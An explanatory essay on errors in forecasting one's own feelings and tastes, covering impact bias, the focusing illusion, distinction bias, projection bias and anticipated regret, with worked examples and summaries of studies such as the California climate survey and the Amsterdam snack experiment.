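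The published averages and spreads give an idea of how much this matters. If the later reports had about the same averages and spread as the forecasts, and the forecasts were no help in ordering students within each camp, the difference between the camps would still produce a correlation of about 0.55. The actual correlation was higher, so the forecasts probably did help to order students within each camp, but the combined figure doesn't show how well. A question about feelings towards Obama's victory may also partly measure political preference, which the students already knew when they made their forecasts.

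In the exam study, which did not have two opposing camps, the correlation between predicted and reported feelings about the grade was 0.31, close to Mathieu and Gosling's average. Levine and colleagues suggest that their design lowered the correlation, because students made a single forecast for "a lower grade than expected", which could mean anything from a slightly disappointing grade to a fail.

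These correlations compare different people facing the same kind of event, whereas a person choosing between two jobs has to rank her own possible futures. This should be easy when one future is good and the other bad, since the Happier Lives Institute report concludes that people predict very accurately whether an event will make them feel positive or negative. Ranking is harder when both futures are good or both are bad.

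### When exaggeration changes the order

Suppose someone whose happiness is usually 5 out of 10 is thinking about three possible futures. The table shows how happy each would actually make her and two sets of forecasts she might make.

| Outcome | Actual happiness | Forecast with uniform exaggeration | Forecast with uneven exaggeration |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year in Lisbon | 7 | 9 | 7 |
| A promotion at home | 6 | 7 | 8 |
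| Losing her job | 4 | 3 | 3 |

The first set of forecasts doubles every departure from her usual level of 5. The forecasts are wrong by 1.33 points on average, but the order is right, so she would choose Lisbon. In the second set, she gets Lisbon exactly right, doubles the effect of losing her job and triples the effect of the promotion. Her average error falls to 1 point, but she would choose the promotion and be less happy than if she had chosen Lisbon. Forecasts with smaller absolute errors can therefore lead to a worse choice.

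More generally, let *b* be her usual happiness and *x* the actual change that an outcome brings. If she exaggerates uniformly, every forecast has the form

forecast = *b* + *kx*

with the same positive *k*, and the order cannot change. If *k* differs between outcomes, two good outcomes with actual gains *x*₁ > *x*₂ > 0 will change places when

*k*₂ / *k*₁ > *x*₁ / *x*₂

In the example, she exaggerates the promotion three times as much as Lisbon, but the actual gain from Lisbon is only twice that from the promotion, so she ranks them in the wrong order. The closer two outcomes are in actual value, the smaller the difference in exaggeration needed to reverse their order.

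Exaggeration, however uneven, can't make people rank a bad outcome above a good one as long as they know which is which. The tendency to exaggerate bad events more than good ones therefore does little harm when people choose between a good event and a bad one. The order can reverse when they compare two good outcomes or two bad ones and exaggerate one much more than the other.

Uniform exaggeration can also do harm. Someone who expects twice as much happiness from Lisbon as it will bring will still rank it first among the three futures. But if she is deciding how large a pay cut to accept, and judges the effects of the lower salary correctly, she will accept too large a cut.

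### Which part of a feeling people predict best

People can also forecast some features of a feeling more accurately than others. Carlson, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Using emotion to guide decisions*, asked 178 final-year medical students to predict how they would feel one evening in the week after learning where they would do their hospital training: how intense their happiness about the result would be, how often they would feel it that day, and how much of the day they would spend in a happy mood. Their average absolute errors were 0.89 for intensity, 1.12 for frequency and 1.62 for duration. The errors were in the same order when student voters forecast their feelings after the 2020 US presidential election, at 0.96, 1.43 and 1.61.

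These figures make duration look harder to predict than it may be. Students rated intensity and frequency on a 9-point scale, but duration on an 11-point scale. As a share of each scale's range, the medical students' errors were about 11 percent for intensity, 14 percent for frequency and 16 percent for duration. The duration question also asked about happy mood in general, without mentioning the training programme. Part of the larger error for duration may therefore come from the difference between general and specific questions that Levine and colleagues had already found.

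The medical students' results also show that forecasts can be nearly unbiased on average even when individual forecasts are inaccurate. On average, the students predicted an intensity of 7.64 and reported 7.53, a difference of 0.11. But individual students missed by 0.89 on average. Some predicted too much happiness and others too little, so their errors largely cancelled out in the group average. Errors of this kind can be present even when *g* is close to zero, including in the combined studies of 2012.

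In both studies, students said they had relied more on the expected intensity of their feelings than on frequency or duration when they ranked training programmes or decided how to vote. Carlson and colleagues see this as a sign that forecasts are useful, since people rely most on the feature they predict best. They also cite research in which life satisfaction depended more on how often people felt happy than on how intensely, so intensity may not be the most useful feature for every decision. Someone who chooses a job by imagining its best moments may forecast those moments well and still misjudge how satisfied she will be.

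The size and direction of the error also depend on which emotions researchers ask about. *Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors* (Patel and Urry, 2024) distinguishes studies that measure separate emotions, such as fear or pride, from studies that measure broader dimensions, such as how pleasant or arousing an experience is. Most of the recent studies it reviews measure separate emotions and combine the answers into overall scores for positive and negative feeling.

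Researchers studying a single event can find that people overestimated, underestimated or accurately predicted their feelings, depending on which feelings they measure. In one study, people running a race had overestimated how nervous and frustrated they would feel and underestimated how confident and proud they would be, but made no significant error about how pleasant the experience would be overall.

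The results that Patel and Urry tabulate are also much more consistent for negative feelings than for positive ones. Sixteen of the 21 results for negative feelings are overestimates. Of the 17 results for positive feelings, six are overestimates and six are underestimates. Some of those underestimates are still examples of impact bias, as when people whose candidate lost an election felt more positive than they had expected. Patel and Urry chose recent studies selectively. They do not claim that the type of measure explains why results differ, and they say researchers need to test this directly.

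They also found that recent studies concentrate on strong, arousing emotions such as excitement, anger and fear. Very few measure predictions of contentment, calm, tiredness or boredom, although these feelings probably take up much more of an ordinary year in Lisbon.

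## The focusing illusion: overweighting whatever is being compared

Someone choosing between Lisbon and home will probably think about the weather. She may be right that Lisbon is sunnier, and right about how much she will enjoy the sun, but still overestimate how much better her life there would be. In *Does Living in California Make People Happy?*, Schkade and Kahneman (1998) named this mistake the focusing illusion, in which people judging a whole give too much weight to the part they are attending to.

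### An error of weights

A simple way to model such a judgment is as a weighted average. Suppose the climate in Lisbon would be 3 points better for her than the climate at home, and the rest of her life 0.4 points worse, mostly because she would see less of her friends. If climate has weight *w* and everything else has the remaining weight, the move changes her satisfaction by

change = 3*w* − 0.4(1 − *w*)

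The table compares the weights that hold once she lives there with the weights she uses while deciding.

| Part of life | Difference | True weight | True effect | Forecast weight | Forecast effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate | +3 | 0.05 | +0.15 | 0.25 | +0.75 |
| Everything else | −0.4 | 0.95 | −0.38 | 0.75 | −0.30 |
| Total | | | −0.23 | | +0.45 |

She expects the move to make her happier, but it makes her slightly less happy. Both differences in the table are correct, so reading more about Lisbon would not help her. The move looks worthwhile at any weight on climate above about 0.12 (0.4 divided by 3.4), so she can make this mistake without being obsessed with the weather.

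She makes the wrong choice here because the two differences favor different places. If the rest of her life were equally good in both, she would still expect too much from the move (0.75 points instead of 0.15), but she would be right to prefer Lisbon.

The focusing illusion is different from ignorance of the facts. Someone who thinks it never rains in Lisbon is misinformed, and a weather report could correct her. Focalism is closer to the focusing illusion, but it concerns what people expect to think about after an event, while the focusing illusion can also distort judgments that involve no future event. In one experiment that Schkade and Kahneman describe, students said how happy they were and how many dates they had been on in the past month. Their answers correlated at 0.12 when the happiness question came first and at 0.66 when the dating question came first. The students were judging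 their present lives, so they could not have been forgetting future distractions.

The focusing illusion and focalism often occur together. People who imagine living in a sunny place may overweight the sun partly because they don't foresee that residents mostly think about other things. Wilson and Gilbert cite the California study as evidence of focalism.

### Students in California and the Midwest

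The study began with the question of how well people can predict the effect of a changed climate on future generations. Schkade and Kahneman recruited 1,993 students at two universities in the Midwest (Michigan and Ohio State) and two in Southern California (UCLA and Irvine). They randomly assigned some students to rate their own lives and others to answer as "a student with your values and interests" at another of the four universities would. That university could be in their own region or the other one.

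Everyone first rated satisfaction with life overall, from −5 to +5, and then satisfaction with 11 aspects of life. They also rated how important each aspect was to the person's wellbeing. The table shows how many points higher California's ratings were than the Midwest's on some of these questions, adjusted for demographic differences between the regions. Negative numbers mean the Midwest's ratings were higher.

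| Satisfaction with | Residents' own ratings | Predicted by Midwesterners | Predicted by Californians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life overall | 0.01 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Overall climate | 2.35 | 3.12 | 2.45 |
| Winter weather | 4.03 | 4.42 | 3.07 |
| Cultural opportunities | 0.10 | 1.27 | 2.12 |
| Job prospects | −0.13 | 0.41 | 0.98 |
| Personal safety | 0.55 | −0.93 | −0.69 |

Students in the two regions were equally satisfied with their lives, but both groups thought Californians would be more satisfied, by about 0.3 of a standard deviation. Roughly 1,100 students rated their own lives, giving a margin of error of about 0.2 points. That is well below the predicted difference, so the equal ratings are unlikely to be due to a small sample.

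The climate ratings are the main reason to think the predictors gave climate too much weight. Californians were much happier with their weather than residents elsewhere, and students elsewhere predicted this fairly well. Californians rated their satisfaction with climate more than 2 points higher but were no more satisfied overall. The students who were predicting expected a similar difference in satisfaction with climate, but they also expected Californians to be more than half a point more satisfied overall.

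Weights can't fully explain the error, because the students also misjudged Californians' satisfaction with several other aspects of life. They expected Californians to be far more satisfied with cultural opportunities, which they were not, and less satisfied with their safety, when Californians were actually more satisfied. Schkade and Kahneman acknowledge that a halo effect may have contributed, with a favorable overall view of California raising the ratings of particular aspects.

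If comparing regions draws attention to climate, students should rate climate as more important when they imagine someone in the other region. They did, but only slightly (3.28 compared with 3.06 on a 5-point scale). In both cases they rated climate below job prospects, money and social life. Students can therefore state sensible priorities and still not apply them when they predict.

The second test was a mediation analysis, which checks whether one belief can statistically account for another. Schkade and Kahneman first measured how strongly the imagined student's region affected predicted overall satisfaction, then checked whether region still mattered among students who gave the same rating to a particular aspect of life, such as winter weather. Region alone had a strong effect (*F* = 26.6, where a larger *F* means stronger evidence of an effect). The effect almost vanished after controlling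 for ratings of winter weather (*F* = 0.2) or cultural opportunities (0.1), and was no longer significant after controlling for overall climate (2.1). It remained significant after controlling for job prospects (9.9) or academic opportunities (15.4).

This fits the idea that students predicted an advantage for Californians because of climate and culture. But each student gave all the ratings on one questionnaire, so a halo effect could have raised the climate and overall ratings together. The comparison with residents' own ratings is stronger evidence.

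### What the California study leaves open

None of the students in the study moved. It compares their beliefs about people in another region with the reports of people who already live there, many of whom grew up there or chose to move there. A student who left Michigan for Los Angeles might enjoy the sun more than the locals do because she remembers Michigan winters, or she might be lonelier than they are. The results are therefore good evidence that students hold a false belief about which region has the more satisfied students, but weaker evidence that any particular student would be wrong to expect a better life after moving.

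The instructions may also have made the illusion stronger than it would be in a real decision. Schkade and Kahneman worded them so that students would not dwell on specifics such as where their parents lived or the higher fees for out-of-state students. Someone really thinking of moving would have to consider both, and these are the kinds of factors that the focusing illusion leads people to underweight.

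Schkade and Kahneman think the climates probably do produce real differences in residents' experience, but that residents report equal satisfaction because people don't consider these differences when asked how satisfied they are with life. They told half the students that the survey was about climate and wellbeing, but this mild reminder did not make climate matter more in their answers.

The California study appears to have no published direct replication. Schkade and Kahneman cite an earlier result by Loewenstein and Frederick about people's own lives. One group predicted how various changes would affect their wellbeing over the next ten years, and another judged how similar changes had affected theirs over the past ten. The first group expected much larger effects than the second reported. That comparison also involves different people, and people may misjudge what affected them in the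 past.

### A housing lottery with a later check

The study of university housing by Dunn, Wilson and Gilbert (2003) avoids two of these problems, because the same students made the forecasts and later lived in the houses, and a lottery decided who lived where. The students expected to be much happier a year later in a desirable house than in an undesirable one, but after a year the two groups were almost equally happy (Wilson and Gilbert, 2005). The lottery makes it hard to attribute this result to cheerful people having ended up in the worse houses.

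Dunn and her co-authors also found that the students, forecasting just before they learned their houses, gave far more weight to the houses' physical features than to social ones. When asked directly, however, the students said social features mattered more to their happiness. The Harvard Crimson (2010), the university's student newspaper, reports that they named social life, community and relationships with roommates as the most important factors.

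A second experiment suggested that the students erred partly because they paid too much attention to whatever distinguished the houses and too little to what was nearly the same in all of them. Social life may have varied little between houses because students moved in with their friends. *Harvard Housing Part 1* (Metropolitansky, Abdilkhay and colleagues, 2019) describes a lottery that students enter in groups of friends, with a guarantee that each group will be housed together. If the rules were similar at the time of the study, a student's closest friends would have lived in the same house, whichever one they were assigned.

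Ignoring a feature that all the options share doesn't distort their ranking, so a student who will have the same friends in any house can reasonably prefer the one with the better dining room. But she may give up too much for it, for example by choosing a house far from her classes.

As in the football and election studies, some students may have misread the question about their overall happiness. That could explain some of the gap between forecast and report, but it would not explain why the students' stated priorities differed from the ones behind their forecasts.

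In *Does the Dream of Home Ownership Rest upon Biased Beliefs?*, Odermatt and Stutzer (2020) used survey data to compare home buyers' forecasts of their life satisfaction in five years with what they later reported. Buyers were more satisfied after moving into their own homes, but the long-term gain was smaller than they had predicted. The abstract of the later published version, reproduced by Neuroscience News, limits this finding to people for whom buying the home was a main reason for moving. This pattern would fit the idea that attention to the purchase inflates its apparent importance, but those buyers may also have got used to their homes faster than they foresaw.

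### Income and mood

Kahneman, Krueger and colleagues (2006) applied the same idea to money and other circumstances in *Would You Be Happier If You Were Richer?* They asked working women what percentage of the previous day they had spent in a bad mood. The women also estimated this percentage for people in various circumstances, and the researchers compared those estimates with the reports of the women who were in those circumstances.

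| Circumstance | Bad mood, reported (%) | Bad mood, predicted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Household income under $20,000 | 32.0 | 57.7 |
| Household income over $100,000 | 19.8 | 25.7 |
| Woman over 40, alone | 21.4 | 41.1 |
| Woman over 40, married | 23.1 | 27.9 |
| Close supervision at work | 36.5 | 64.3 |
| No close supervision at work | 19.1 | 22.3 |
| No health insurance | 26.6 | 49.7 |
| Excellent benefits | 22.2 | 19.2 |

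The women with low incomes did spend more time in a bad mood than the women with high incomes, but the gap was 12 percentage points, compared with a predicted 32. The estimates for the less fortunate groups were 20 to 28 points too high, while the other estimates were wrong by 6 points or less. Kahneman and colleagues interpret this as a general overestimate of bad moods combined with a focusing illusion.

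Ignorance could also explain the figures. A woman on a comfortable income may be wrong about how a poorer woman spends her day, and the study did not ask what she believed about it. Kahneman and colleagues point to a similar error about wealth, in which people who imagine being richer may picture more time for watching a large television or playing golf. In fact, American time-use data show that richer people spend slightly more time on active leisure such as exercise, but much less on passive leisure such as watching television. Men with family incomes above $100,000 spent 20 percent of their waking time on passive leisure, compared with 35 percent for men with family incomes below $20,000. The higher-income men also spent more of their waking time working and commuting.

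The 2006 paper also made the wider claim that income has little to do with how people feel from moment to moment. Among 745 women in Ohio, household income correlated at 0.32 with life satisfaction but only 0.06 with average happiness over the episodes of the previous day. Later research has weakened that claim. *Experienced well-being rises with income* (Killingsworth, 2021) analysed more than a million real-time reports of feelings from people in the United States. Wellbeing rose linearly with the logarithm of income, so doubling an income went with about the same gain at any level, including above $80,000.

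This contradicted a 2010 finding by Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton that happiness levelled off at an income somewhere between $60,000 and $90,000. The two sides then reanalysed the real-time data together in *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023) and found that happiness did level off, but only among the least happy 20 percent of people. According to Knowledge at Wharton, a business school publication, happiness in this group stopped rising at about $100,000, while in the happiest group it rose faster above that income.

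Someone who expects people with higher incomes to be in better moods is therefore more right than the 2006 paper implied. Participants in the later studies weren't asked to predict anything, so those studies don't show how much people overestimate the difference. The main evidence on that is still the comparison in the table, where the reported figures for the two income groups come from only 64 and 59 women. Because it compares richer people with poorer ones, it also doesn't show how much a raise would improve a given person's mood.

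### Why comparing side by side invites the error

People usually compare options before choosing, but afterwards they live with only one of them. Hsee and Zhang (2004) argued in *Distinction Bias* that this change causes mistaken forecasts. When people see two options side by side (joint evaluation), the difference between them is easy to see and looks important, but when they see one option on its own (single evaluation), they have nothing to compare it with. Someone choosing between two flats can see that one living room is slightly bigger, but once she has moved in, she no longer has the smaller room for comparison.

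Comparison can thus distort the weights in two ways. It draws attention away from what the options share, as in the housing study, and it makes a difference of degree more noticeable than it will be in daily life. Hsee and Zhang did not expect the second effect for differences of kind, because people can notice those without a comparison. For example, a writer who has sold no books knows that something is missing without hearing about a more successful writer.

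In *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*, Anvari, Olsen and colleagues (2021) repeated two experiments from the original study of distinction bias with 824 online participants. In the first, people imagined selling different numbers of books. Those who saw the options together predicted a bigger difference in happiness between selling 80 and 160 copies, or between 160 and 240, than was found when people judged each number separately. As in the original study, they did not exaggerate the difference between selling none and selling 80. The second experiment, which involved copying and pasting 10 or 25 positive or negative words, did not consistently reproduce the original result. FORRT's *Distinction Bias* entry, in a public atlas of replications, lists no other attempt and classes the outcome as mixed.

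The part that held up used imagined book sales, so it is evidence that the format of a question changes people's predictions, but not that those predictions differ from what authors feel. The format still matters for human ratings. A rater choosing between a year in Lisbon and a year at home sees the two descriptions together. If they mention sunshine and salary but not friends, she has little reason to think about friends.

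## Projection bias: judging future tastes by present ones

A rater's state when she reads the descriptions can also distort her choice. On a freezing evening in February, a year of Lisbon sunshine may appeal to her more than it would in June. She knows the cold won't last, but she may not allow for this enough. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, called this mistake projection bias. People usually know which way their tastes will change but underestimate how much.

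### A forecast between two tastes

Loewenstein and his co-authors wrote the bias as a weighted average:

*ũ*(*c*, *s*′ | *s*) = (1 − *α*) *u*(*c*, *s*′) + *α* *u*(*c*, *s*)

Here *c* is what a person will consume or experience, such as a meal, a climate or a medical treatment. Her state is anything that changes how much she enjoys *c*, such as hunger, mood or how used to it she is. It is *s* when she makes the forecast and *s*′ when she will have the experience. So *u*(*c*, *s*′) is how good the experience will actually be for her, *u*(*c*, *s*) is how good it would be in her present state, and *ũ* is her forecast.

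The number *α*, between 0 and 1, measures the strength of the bias. If *α* is 0, her forecast is correct, and if it is 1, she expects her tastes not to change. For values in between, she predicts the direction of the change correctly but underestimates its size.

Suppose a hungry diner has to order dessert at the start of a meal. Chocolate cake would be worth 7 to her now, but only 2 after the main course. Coffee is worth 3 to her whether she is hungry or full. If her *α* is 0.4, her forecast for the cake is

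0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 7 = 4.0

Her forecast for the coffee is 3, which is correct because her taste for coffee doesn't change. She orders the cake and gets 2 when she could have had 3. She did realise she would want the cake less later, since she lowered its value from 7 to 4. Her forecast for the cake is 2 + 5*α*, so she would make the same mistake with any *α* above 0.2.

Like uneven exaggeration, the bias can reverse her ranking because it inflates only the option whose value depends on her hunger.

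The same bias can lead people to buy too many durable goods. Suppose a tent costs the equivalent of 60 points and will give its owner 10 days of use, worth 5 points a day on average. The tent is worth only 50 points to her, so she would do better not to buy it. But if she has an *α* of 0.4 and shops on a day when camping would be worth 9 points to her, she values each future day at 6.6 points and the tent at 66, so she buys it. On a day when she doesn't feel like camping, she undervalues the tent, but she can easily correct that mistake by coming back to the shop. Loewenstein and colleagues conclude that people who have many chances to buy, and few to undo a purchase, will on average buy too much.

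They also point out that this simple formula is too restrictive to be a general definition. It uses one *α* for every kind of state, so someone who is neither thirsty nor addicted to cocaine would have to be equally bad at imagining both. It also can't describe a case where full people understand hunger well but hungry people don't understand being full. They mention noise as a possible exception to the claim that people get the direction right, because people seem to expect to get used to it but tend to find it more irritating over time.

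### Hunger and snacks

*Time's Influence* (Gülüm Taş, Maknoon and Rezaei, 2026), a systematic review of biases in decisions about the future, included 18 empirical studies of projection bias and 37 of impact bias. One of the clearest studies of projection bias is *Predicting Hunger* (Read and van Leeuwen, 1998), a field experiment with 200 employees of banks, shops, a hospital and other workplaces in Amsterdam.

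The experimenters offered each employee a free snack, to be delivered a week later. The employees could choose fruit (an apple or a banana) or something less healthy, such as a chocolate bar or crisps. Some chose late in the afternoon, when most people are hungry, and others right after lunch. Half of each group would get the snack late in the afternoon, and half right after lunch. The table shows the percentage in each of the resulting four groups of 50 who chose an unhealthy snack.

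| State when choosing | Snack due when hungry (%) | Snack due after lunch (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | 78 | 42 |
| Just had lunch | 56 | 26 |

In both rows, more employees chose an unhealthy snack for the late afternoon, so they took into account how hungry they would be. But their present hunger also affected their choice, even though it had no bearing on what they would want a week later.

If the people who chose and ate in the same state show what people in that state really want, the table also roughly shows the size of the bias. Hungry employees choosing for after lunch should have dropped from 78 percent to 26 percent, or 52 points, but they dropped only 36, missing about 31 percent of the change. Employees who had just eaten and were choosing for a hungry moment missed about 42 percent of the change. These figures suggest that the bias is substantial in both directions, but they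 are not estimates of *α*, which applies to how much people enjoy something rather than to the share who choose it.

The assumption behind that calculation is questionable. When the experimenters let the employees change their minds a week later, many more wanted an unhealthy snack than had chosen one in advance. Read and van Leeuwen attribute this to the extra weight people give to immediate pleasure. So even the advance choices made in the matching state were not an exact record of what people would want on the day. The extra weight on immediate pleasure doesn't explain the difference between hungry and full employees, since they all chose a week ahead. Tiredness might explain some of that difference, because people who choose late in the afternoon are also near the end of a working day.

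The study's participants also did not have to predict a feeling. A hungry employee may have wrongly predicted what she would enjoy next week, or she may have simply picked what looked good.

### Coats, cars and the weather

Outside experiments, researchers have mostly tested projection bias using the weather, which changes people's tastes and is beyond shoppers' control. Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang (2007), in *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders*, studied mail orders of cold-weather items. Someone who orders a winter coat on a very cold day tends to overvalue it and may return it once the weather is milder. They estimated that an item was 3.95 percent more likely to be returned if the temperature was 30°F (about 17°C) lower on the day it was ordered. This is a relative increase, so a return rate of 20 percent, for example, would rise to about 20.8 percent.

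*The Psychological Effect of Weather on Car Purchases* (Busse et al., 2015) reports a similar pattern in car sales. Buyers were more likely to choose a convertible when the weather was unusually warm and clear, and a four-wheel-drive vehicle after snow. Most people keep a car for years, so the weather on the day they buy it is a poor guide to the weather they will drive in.

Some of these purchases may be sensible. Someone can learn on a cold morning that her old coat is too thin, and a test drive in a convertible is more informative with the roof down. The returned coats are evidence of projection bias because people who had merely been reminded that they needed a coat should not be more likely to return it. However, cold days could also attract less committed customers, who return more of what they buy in any weather.

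Attention is a rival explanation that is harder to rule out. Hot weather may produce a focusing illusion about heat, even in people who know how much they will enjoy a cool room in October. *Daily Temperature and Sales of Energy-using Durables* found that shops sold more air conditioners on hot days and fewer tumble dryers on hot, windy days, while the weather had no effect on sales of appliances that are equally useful in any weather. People shopping for an air conditioner also searched less on hotter days, and the extra units sold were less efficient. The study concludes that models of memory and attention can explain this behaviour. People in hot flats also have a good reason to hurry, so a short search is not necessarily a mistake.

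Returns don't prove that customers mispredicted their tastes either, because a customer's attention to the cold can fade as quickly as her taste for warm coats. The field studies therefore show that a passing state affects decisions with long-lasting consequences, but they can't show how much of the effect comes from mispredicted tastes. The distinction may not matter much at first to someone collecting ratings, since the weather that day influences the answer either way.

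### Plans made while rested

Tiredness is easier to study than weather because an experimenter can produce it. Kaufmann (2021), in *Projection Bias in Effort Choices*, models how projection bias would affect someone who tires as she works. The model's example is Anna, a student with an exam tomorrow and an *α* of 0.5. Each hour of study is worth 3 points to her. Studying is effortless at first but gets steadily more unpleasant, and after *e* hours the unpleasantness of continuing is equivalent to losing *e* points an hour.

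Before she starts, she doesn't find studying unpleasant, so she expects it to become only half as unpleasant as it will. She thinks the unpleasantness will reach 3 points an hour after six hours, so she plans to study for six. After two hours she is more tired and cuts the plan to four hours in total. The unpleasantness actually reaches 3 points an hour after three hours, and she stops.

Three hours is also the best amount of study for her. Her plans were wrong all day, but she could change them, so the bias did her no harm. If she had promised a friend in the morning to study for six hours, she would have put in 18 points of effort for 18 points of benefit and gained nothing, whereas stopping after three hours leaves her 4.5 points better off. Kaufmann shows that even without a promise, the student can lose out when she has two tasks to do one after the other. She spends too long on the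 first because she expects to have more energy for the second than she will.

A rating of a hypothetical future is more like the promise than like Anna's actual day, because the rater answers once, in whatever state she is in, and cannot later correct the answer from experience.

### Guessing what other people want

Raters often have to judge what would be good for someone else. People might be better at this than at predicting their own future tastes, because another person's circumstances are more obviously different from their own. *An Experiment on Interpersonal Projection Bias* (Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch, 2021) tested this idea with 1,566 online participants and a deliberately tedious task, counting how often a symbol appeared in a grid of 150 characters.

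One group of participants, the workers, did either 5 rounds of the task and were still fresh, or 20 rounds and were tired. They then stated the largest number of extra rounds they would do for a bonus, under rules that gave them an incentive to answer honestly. Fresh workers were willing to do 10.64 rounds per dollar, and tired workers 6.81.

Other participants, the predictors, guessed these averages and earned 50 cents for each guess within 5 rounds of the true number. They did the same task themselves and guessed after 5 rounds, after 20, or both times. The table compares the workers' answers with the guesses, in rounds per dollar. For predictors in a different state from the workers, it uses only first guesses, because an earlier guess might have influenced a later one.

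| Workers | Actual willingness | Guess by predictors in the same state | Guess by predictors in the other state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 10.64 | 10.81 | 8.44 |
| Tired | 6.81 | 6.65 | 10.22 |

Predictors in the same state as the workers were right on average. Fresh predictors overestimated how much tired people would work by about 50 percent, and tired predictors underestimated how much fresh people would work by about 21 percent.

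Ignorance probably explains some of the 50 percent. Fresh predictors had done only 5 rounds and didn't know what 20 would feel like. Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch estimate that this uncertainty accounts for about half of the error. It doesn't explain the tired predictors' error, because they had been fresh a short time before.

Predictors guessed twice how many rounds of counting fresh workers, who had done only 5, would be willing to do for two dollars. When the predictors were fresh themselves, their average guess was 21.6, close to the true figure of 21.3. After 15 more rounds of counting, they lowered it to 17.4, although they had learned nothing new about fresh workers. The revision cost them money, because about a quarter fewer of their guesses were close enough to earn the bonus.

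Not every group of tired predictors guessed too low, however. One group first guessed about tired workers while fresh themselves, and guessed far too high. When they later guessed about fresh workers while tired, their average was 22.5, slightly above the true figure. Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch suspect that the high first guess pulled up the second. With all the tired predictors combined, the underestimate is smaller and only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.049).

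Like the medical students' forecasts, fresh predictors' guesses about fresh workers were right on average but often far off individually. They missed the true figure by an average of 11 rounds, about half the figure itself, but their errors largely cancelled out. When the predictors were all in a different state from the workers, their errors tended to be in the same direction, so collecting more guesses would not have helped. Rested, comfortable raters judging what exhausted or frightened people would want could be wrong in the same systematic way, though the experiment tested only tiredness and only a counting task.

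People did somewhat better when they predicted their own behaviour. Another 298 workers guessed, after 5 rounds, how many extra rounds they would be willing to do after 20. They guessed 22.1 on average and later said 17.0, an overestimate of about 30 percent, compared with 50 percent for guesses about other people. The comparison is not exact, because these workers earned a bonus if their later answer was close to their guess, which may have encouraged them to repeat the guess.

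Other research has found errors of similar size. Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch cite estimates of *α* between 0.31 and 0.50 from the catalogue orders, and between 0.27 and 0.53 from Augenblick and Rabin's earlier experiment on unpleasant work. Someone who knew a rater's *α* and her state could in principle correct her forecasts, but these ranges are wide and come from only two settings.

### Passing states and lasting change

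Hunger and tiredness pass within hours, so researchers can ask the same person again after she has eaten or slept. Answers can differ greatly between such states, even on serious questions. Loewenstein and colleagues cite a study of 168 cancer patients in end-of-life care, who rated their will to live on a 100-point scale. The ratings fluctuated by an average of 30 percent over 12 hours and by more than 60 percent over 30 days. Someone who asks such a patient about treatment learns only what she wants that day, but by asking several times can at least see how much her answer varies.

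Other states last for years. People get used to an illness or a higher income, become addicted or grow older, and they can't return to their earlier state to compare. The formula covers these cases too, with *s* standing for how accustomed or addicted a person is, but the evidence is harder to interpret because studies often compare different people.

On a scale where 0 is as bad as death and 1 is perfect health, people who were not patients predicted that life on dialysis would rate 0.39, while dialysis patients rated their lives at 0.56. Loewenstein and colleagues report that making the scale more precise widened the gap, which suggests that the difference did not arise because patients used the scale differently. Another study asked people waiting for a kidney transplant to predict their quality of life a year later, then followed up with them. Those who got a kidney had overestimated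 their quality of life, and those who did not had underestimated it.

Researchers could equally call these results impact bias. One explanation for impact bias is projection bias, in which people judge a condition by how it would feel to them now, before they have got used to it. In support, Loewenstein and colleagues mention experiments in which getting people to think about adaptation brought their predictions closer to patients' reports, while getting them to think about other parts of life did not.

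Smoking can change tastes for the worse. Of American high school students who smoked less than one cigarette a day, 15 percent thought they might be smoking in five years, but 42 percent were. These students may have underestimated how strongly they would come to crave cigarettes, which would be projection bias, or they may have overestimated their willpower.

The formula also assumes that a person's future tastes are the correct standard for her forecast. That is reasonable for a snack but doubtful for smoking. A teenager who correctly foresees that she will crave cigarettes at 20 has no reason to count satisfying that craving in favour of starting. The same doubt applies to changes in what a person values. Someone who judges a future by her present values may have failed to foresee how they will change, or she may have foreseen the change but not accept the new values as a guide. The formula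 is even less useful when an experience would change her values beyond recognition.

*The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013) tested whether people foresee lasting changes in themselves. More than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 took part. Some reported how much their personality, values or preferences had changed over the past ten years, and others predicted how much theirs would change over the next ten. At every age, people thought they had changed a good deal but expected to change much less. In one study, one group said they would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years' time, while another group would pay only $80 to see their favourite band from ten years earlier.

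The gap may come partly from memory, since people can exaggerate how much they have changed. For personality, Quoidbach and colleagues checked this against a survey that tested the same adults twice, about a decade apart. The measured change was larger than the change people predicted. The researchers had no such check for values and preferences.

Even a real gap between predicted and actual change may not be an error. Suppose someone rates her interest in politics at 5 out of 10 and thinks it is equally likely to be 3 or 7 in ten years. Her best single prediction is 5. A researcher who compares this with her later answer will find a predicted change of 0 and an actual change of 2, although she fully expected to change. The Amsterdam office workers, by contrast, knew that they would want chocolate more when they were hungry. Projection bias describes people who know which way their tastes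 will change, and many people may not know this about their values ten years from now.

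## Overpredicted regret and loss, and the preference for leaving things as they are

Someone who misjudges her future tastes may be too eager or too reluctant to change her circumstances. If she overestimates how much a loss or a mistake would hurt, she will usually be too reluctant. Anticipated regret, loss aversion and status quo bias can all lead people to leave things as they are. They often occur together, but a person can have one without the others.

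Regret is the unpleasant feeling that a different decision would have left one better off now, and anticipated regret is expecting to feel it. Loss-averse people give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. A simple model multiplies every loss by a number λ (lambda) greater than 1. Most people turn down a coin toss unless they could win about twice what they could lose, which corresponds to a λ of about 2. Status quo bias is an unjustified preference for an option because it is the existing one.

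A game in Nautilus' *The Power of Regret* shows that regret can occur without loss. A player chooses between two cups and wins $5 if hers covers a red die. If she picks the wrong cup, she loses no money but may still regret her choice. Loss aversion can also occur without regret. An employee whose boss is about to raise or cut her pay may dread the cut more than she would enjoy an equal raise, but she has made no decision to regret. And someone who thinks a 40-hour week must be right because it is the custom shows status quo bias without imagining any loss or regret.

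Loss aversion and anticipated regret can even favour change. If an employee's office is closing and she will lose her job if she stays, loss aversion may make her prefer a transfer to Lisbon. She may also go because she expects to regret never having lived abroad.

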